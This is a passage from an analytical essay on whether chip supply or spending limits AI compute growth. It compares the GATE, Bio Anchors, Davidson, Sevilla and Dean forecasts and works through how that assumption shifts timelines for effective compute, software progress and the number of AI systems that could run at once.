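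GATE's defaults do less well at reproducing the growth of 2025. They put the compute available to run AI at the start of that year at 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and spending at $200 billion. If that is the whole stock of compute, this spending makes it grow at a pace of about 2.7-fold a year after allowing for worn-out chips, which is close to the actual tripling. But Epoch AI's later chip data imply a starting stock of about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, which the same spending would increase by only 12 percent.

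Even if spending is $400 billion and each dollar buys twice as much compute, the stock grows only about 1.6-fold, which is too little to match 2025. With the lowest settings for the exponent and timescale, $400 billion roughly doubles the stock even without the cheaper compute. The evidence from 2025 therefore supports the low end of GATE's range, at least while manufacturers still had capacity to reassign and new fabs planned years earlier.

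GATE also assumes that a large enough payment brings more compute immediately, though real fabs take years to open however much buyers offer. A single curve therefore can't be right for both the first month after a demand shock and the third year. Compared with GATE's defaults, the curve should be much steeper for the first few months and much flatter after three years.

GATE's extra cost also differs from a real shortage because it represents real resources used up when the economy expands too fast. When Micron charges more for the same memory, most of the extra money becomes profit, which Micron can spend on fabs or return to shareholders. Buyers pay more in both cases, but the world as a whole loses resources only in GATE's. A planner with GATE's cost function might therefore hold back investment that would be worthwhile if the higher price were mostly profit.

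Willingness to pay also matters in GATE, because the planner stops investing when more compute is not worth its cost. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain how much work AI could automate, which would tend to lower investment. Epoch AI built the model as an interactive tool, so the growth of chip supply in it depends on the settings a user chooses.

### Projections from factory plans

Other forecasters start with production plans. In Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu, Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. They considered limits from electric power, chips, data and the delays that arise when a run spreads over more chips, and found that power was a tighter limit than chips. For chips, they treated packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main limits and assumed that production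 would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. Their median estimate was that one run could use 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million), enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Dean (2025) made a shorter forecast in *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies the scenario *AI 2027*. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. Making more chips would multiply the stock by about 1.65 a year, and making better ones by 1.35.

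The table compares these assumptions with the growth that Epoch AI's data and the industry's packaging estimates imply:

| Yearly growth | Assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production, in wafers | 1.3–2 times (Sevilla and colleagues), 1.65 times (Dean) | about 1.5 times in 2025 |
| CoWoS packaging capacity | 1.3–2 times (Sevilla and colleagues) | about 2.2 times a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 |
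| Compute per chip or wafer | 1.35 times (Dean) | about 1.8 times per wafer in 2025 |

The comparison is approximate because neither forecast directly predicted AI's use of advanced wafers, but both were about right on wafer growth. Packaging grew faster than Sevilla and colleagues allowed for, and chips improved faster than Dean expected. Dean's figure for chip improvement is closer to the 1.45-fold yearly gain in 8-bit speed per wafer from the H100 to Rubin, so 2025 may have been an unusually good year.

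Dean's total for 2027 is still achievable. The stock of AI chips was about 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, including about 10 million added during 2025. If yearly output keeps growing 2.5-fold, manufacturers will add 25 million in 2026 and 62 million in 2027, bringing the total to about 102 million. If output only doubles each year, the total will be 75 million.

These projections are most reliable for the next two or three years, because any fab that will produce much by then is already under construction. Beyond that, they mostly reflect the demand manufacturers expected when they made their plans, which can change. ASML's plans, for example, changed a good deal within 2026. The projections may therefore be right that a sudden rise in demand can add little to supply next year, but understate how much it could add by 2030.

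### Why chips can be scarce without stopping the largest runs

The 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing before 2030. CNAS, also in 2026, calls chips a binding limit already. But the Safety Report's finding concerns a single run, which uses a small part of the world's chips, while CNAS is describing all demand for chips, including serving customers, research and many companies' training runs.

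A rough calculation shows how much room one run has. If the largest run kept growing roughly fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, it would need about 5 × 10²⁹ in 2030. The table takes output of 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, assumes different growth after that and ignores retired chips:

| Growth in yearly output after 2026 | Stock at the end of 2030 | Largest run as a share of the FLOP that stock could perform in a year |
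|---|---|---|
| None | 140 million | about 12% |
| 1.6-fold a year | 410 million | about 4% |

The share in the first row is close to Davidson's realistic maximum of 10 percent, even though that row assumes that chip output stops growing. In the second row, output grows at the pace Davidson's estimates imply, and the share is well below the maximum. Training uses chips at less than full speed, so the run would occupy a larger share of the chips than these percentages indicate. At 40 percent of full speed, it would need nearly 30 percent of the world's chips for a whole year in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

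A shortage can still slow the largest training runs, because the chips have other uses. Anthropic, which says it already lacks the compute to meet customer demand, could train a larger model by serving fewer customers, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for the next model. The Safety Report's conclusion therefore depends on developers being willing to give up that revenue or outbid other companies for chips. The conclusion also has little bearing on how many copies of a finished model the world could run, which depends on the total stock of chips.

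### The rules side by side

| Model | What limits supply | Growth rate | Can the price of compute rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bio Anchors* | nothing on the production side; a developer's spending sets the pace | spending on the largest run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of American GDP | no, FLOP per dollar follows its own trend |
| Full Takeoff Model | how fast the industry can make chips | 25% more chips a year, plus better chips | Davidson leaves price rises out |
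| GATE | the extra cost of expanding quickly | the planner chooses it | yes, tenfold if the stock doubles in a year |
| Sevilla and colleagues | packaging and high-bandwidth memory | 30–100% more chips a year | not part of the estimate |
| Dean | planned chip production | stock grows 2.25-fold a year | not part of the estimate |

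## What the assumption does to forecasts of effective compute

These models differ in many ways, so comparing their forecasts cannot show how much depends on the assumption about what limits chip supply. An example that changes only this assumption shows its effect more clearly. Suppose spending on AI compute triples every year. A forecaster who thinks spending limits chip production multiplies this growth by the growth in FLOP per dollar. One who thinks factories limit it multiplies the growth in AI wafers by the growth in compute per wafer. The inputs are illustrative.

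| Yearly change | Spending-limited path | Supply-limited path |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3 times | 3 times |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.4 times | 0.8 times (a result) |
| AI wafers | not part of the calculation | 1.6 times |
| Compute per wafer | not part of the calculation | 1.5 times |
| Compute bought | 4.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Price of compute | falls 29% | rises 25% |

After three years, yearly purchases of compute are 74 times their starting level on the spending-limited path and 14 times on the supply-limited path. Buyers spend the same amount on both paths but get 5.4 times as much compute on the spending-limited one.

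The supply-limited inputs are close to recent experience, while the tripling of spending represents a demand shock that continues for years. The four largest cloud companies' capex grew 84 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, compute on the spending-limited path would grow 2.6-fold a year, and the gap between the two paths after three years would be only 24 percent. The paths coincide if spending grows about 1.7-fold a year.

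The whole industry could not triple its spending every year for long, because three years of tripling would take the four companies' $730 billion to nearly $20 trillion, far more than they could finance. A 5.4-fold gap is therefore close to the most the chip assumption could plausibly produce in three years. If spending tripled once and then grew 1.7-fold a year, the gap would stay at 1.75-fold until new fabs narrowed it.

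### Faster software makes the chip assumption matter less

Effective compute also depends on software. If compute grows by a factor *c* each year and software by a factor *s*, a 10,000-fold gain in effective compute takes

years = ln(10,000) ÷ [ln(c) + ln(s)]

Davidson thinks this gain separates AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks from AI that could do all of them. If software improves threefold a year, the gain takes 3.6 years on the spending-limited path and 4.7 years on the supply-limited path, so a 5.4-fold difference in compute shifts the date by only about a year.

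Estimates of software progress vary widely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several. One puts progress in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, at threefold a year, and another puts progress across the whole training process at tenfold. A third finds only 1.5-fold progress for small models. The highest estimate here comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

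| Software progress a year | Spending-limited path | Supply-limited path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.0 years | 7.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | 3.6 years | 4.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 2.9 years | 5 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 months |

After three years, the supply-limited path is behind by a factor of 5.4 in every row. Faster software progress only shortens the time needed to make up that shortfall, to about ten months at threefold progress and six months at tenfold.

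The 60-fold figure is probably too high for this purpose. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match existing models falls, and matching a model is probably easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can learn from the model it is trying to match. MIRI's calculation also uses subjective weights for different capability levels.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts software progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. Depending on the rate within that interval, the chip assumption moves the date by 3 to 19 months.

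### Using old chips and a larger share of new ones

The gap is smaller for the compute that developers can actually use, because they keep their old chips. At the start of 2026, about 10 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents dated from the previous year. Starting from that ratio and ignoring retired chips, the spending-limited path exceeds the supply-limited path by these factors:

| After | Yearly output | Installed stock |
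|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 years | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Even if output stopped growing altogether, the installed stock would triple in three years.

The largest training run can also take a larger share of the world's chips. In the summary Open Philanthropy published in 2023, Davidson estimated that this share could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 it would have room to rise only by a factor of 10 to 100.

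If the share rises threefold a year, as in the higher of Davidson's two estimates, and software also improves threefold a year, the 10,000-fold gain takes 2.5 years on the spending-limited path and 3.0 years on the supply-limited path. The difference between the paths falls from about twelve months to less than six. If the share can rise only tenfold in total, the difference is about nine months.

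Without more chips, a developer can enlarge its largest training run only by taking compute from other work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If OpenAI had raised the share for final runs to 50 percent without adding chips, those runs could have been five times larger, but compute for experiments and other training would have fallen by 44 percent. Epoch AI warns that running fewer or smaller experiments would make it harder to discover better algorithms.

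### Whether better software needs more compute

The example so far assumes that software improves at the same pace on both paths. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that compute for experiments is the only input that limits software research. They use a standard economic model in which ideas get harder to find as a field advances. With steady growth in compute, software progress settles at

growth rate of software = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute for experiments

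Here λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up with more experiments, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of software.

In the example, suppose software improves threefold a year on the spending-limited path, where compute grows 4.2-fold. The ratio λ ÷ β is then ln(3) ÷ ln(4.2), or 0.77. On the supply-limited path, software improves only about twofold a year, and the 10,000-fold gain takes 6.0 years. The chip assumption therefore delays the gain by 2.3 years instead of one year.

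Faster software no longer does much to narrow the gap between the two paths. If software improved tenfold a year on the spending-limited path, it would improve only about fourfold on the supply-limited path, and the 10,000-fold gain would take 2.5 years on the first path and 4.0 years on the second. Under this rule, the supply-limited path always takes 64 percent longer, however fast software improves.

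Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, that slowdown delays the date when AI can complete one-month tasks with a 50 percent success rate from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

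The dates already look too late. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the length of these tasks has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. If that pace continues, AI will complete tasks lasting several months by mid-2028. The delays would probably be shorter too, because a slowdown in compute can't delay milestones that AI reaches before the slowdown starts.

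Researchers disagree about whether software research depends this heavily on compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, compute and researchers were substitutes, so a lab could make up for a lack of compute by adding researchers. When they accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models, the two looked like complements in the same data, meaning that each is of limited use without the other.

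The main question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues say they might, because researchers may learn little from a small experiment about what works at a much larger scale. If so, more efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck by themselves, since they would reduce the compute needed for training runs and experiments by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions.

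OpenAI's heavy use of compute for experiments shows that experiments were worth paying for while compute was growing fast, but it does not show how well researchers would manage with less compute.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which progress depends on researchers as well as compute. Halving the growth of compute then slowed progress by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small only because the calculation has OpenAI's staff growing just 1.6-fold a year. AI systems could increase the amount of research labour much faster. With the same formula, if compute grows 2.4-fold a year, software improves about 1.8-fold when labour grows 1.6-fold, and 5.7-fold when labour grows tenfold. This still assumes that labour can partly replace compute. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, much of the extra labour would be wasted.

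A slowdown in compute could also reduce software progress for a reason unrelated to experiments. Suppose a new algorithm needs half as much compute as the old one for a small model and a tenth as much for a large one. As developers move from small models to large ones, they measure a tenfold improvement, but a factor of five came from the larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that much past progress depended on scale in this way, including the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) If so, a forecast that assumes the past rate of software progress alongside slower growth in compute is too optimistic, even if researchers keep having good ideas at the same pace.

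With threefold software progress, a delay of 1 to 2.3 years is therefore a more sensible estimate than one year. The low end assumes that software progress doesn't depend on compute, which seems unlikely given how much developers spend on experiments. The high end assumes that researchers, whether human or AI, contribute nothing to it.

### How AI could speed up chip supply

AI can improve software much faster than it can increase chip production. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while hardware improvements typically require years of manufacturing and construction. Better chip designs fall in between, because they need new masks and samples but not always a new fab.

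In theory, the gain from chip research is large. Davidson fitted a model to past data in which each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative spending was growing by about 5 percent a year. If AI suddenly made each year's research effort ten times as large, the total would grow by 50 percent in the first year, which would eventually raise FLOP per dollar 7.6-fold. Better designs alone are unlikely to achieve this, because much of the past improvement came from smaller transistors, which require new manufacturing processes.

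AI tools have already sped up individual design steps, such as adapting Nvidia's circuits to a new process, but the whole schedule shrinks much less because the remaining steps still take months.

Building fabs faster also requires physical work. AI could plan construction and find faults in machines, but people or machines would still have to pour concrete, polish mirrors and install equipment. Davidson makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task, but with no additional machines or equipment, would speed up hardware research about 100-fold and raise total economic output only sixfold. The contrast makes sense, and making chips depends on machines even more than most production does. Epoch AI says robots might speed up construction but considers this very speculative.

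Another illustrative calculation shows why the order matters. It starts from the supply-limited path with threefold software progress. In one case, AI-designed chips start to arrive after two years, and compute per wafer then doubles each year instead of growing 1.5-fold. In another, AI and robots start to speed up fab construction after four years, and the number of AI wafers then triples each year instead of growing 1.6-fold.

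| Help from AI | Growth in compute once it starts | Time to a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 times a year | 4.7 years |
| Better designs, after 2 years | 3.2 times a year | 4.3 years |
| Faster fab construction, after 4 years | 4.5 times a year | 4.5 years |

Faster construction adds more compute each year once it starts, but it saves only about two months because most of the gain has happened by then. Better designs save four months. If the same gain took ten years, for example because software progress was slow, faster construction would matter much more.

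AI can also increase chip supply by earning money to pay for it. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run but does work worth $20 or $200. Companies would then have a reason to invest trillions of dollars in chips. At first, though, much of the money would go to higher rents, since an AI company could pay several times the usual price and still make a profit.

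Cunningham and colleagues include this financial feedback in their model. They assume that when AI raises income by one percent, investment buys one percent more compute. They note that a single growing company can buy more chips without much effect on prices, but an entire industry can't. If buyers spend a set budget whatever the price, and the supply elasticity is *e*, a one percent larger budget buys only *e* ÷ (1 + *e*) percent more compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, the part of the feedback that runs through compute is a third as strong as they assume. It grows stronger over several years as manufacturers build fabs.

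Software progress could also accelerate itself while the number of chips stays the same. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI fully automated AI research and compute imposed no limit, the pace of software progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. In that case, the chip assumption would hardly affect when developers reached a given level of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress could sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent per point since coding agents launched, although they think it has been rising.

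### Which forecasts change most

The number of AI systems that can run at once changes most, because it depends directly on the installed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could support about 20 million AI researchers, within a factor of ten either way, if expert-level systems needed no more compute to run than today's. They divide the 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI could generate in a day by about 500,000 tokens for a day's research. If OpenAI kept its share of the world's compute and each system still needed the same amount to run, the number would reach 1.3 billion in three years on the spending-limited path and about 310 million on the supply-limited path.

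Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects people's interest in AI systems with stable goals and personalities, not compute, to limit how many there are. This is plausible for AI companions and assistants, because the number of people limits demand for them. It is less convincing for AI workers and researchers, because a company can profitably run another copy as long as its work is worth more than the rent on the chips.

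The assumption affects the largest training run least over the next several years. If a developer wants to increase the physical compute in its largest run fivefold a year, the run's share of the world's compute has to roughly double every year on the supply-limited path. The developer can keep this up for about three years if the share can still rise tenfold, and for about six if it can rise a hundredfold. The chip limit would reduce experiments and the capacity to serve customers sooner.

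The date when AI can do all cognitive tasks falls between the two. With threefold software progress, a limit on chip supply delays it by about a year if software research needs no extra compute, and by about 2.3 years if it depends entirely on compute. A developer can reduce the delay to months by giving its largest training run a larger share of its chips. Replacing people throughout the economy would take longer, because it requires enough chips to run all the copies of the AI. In Davidson's model, a lack of chips to run them rarely holds automation back, but the margin is smaller when there are fewer chips.
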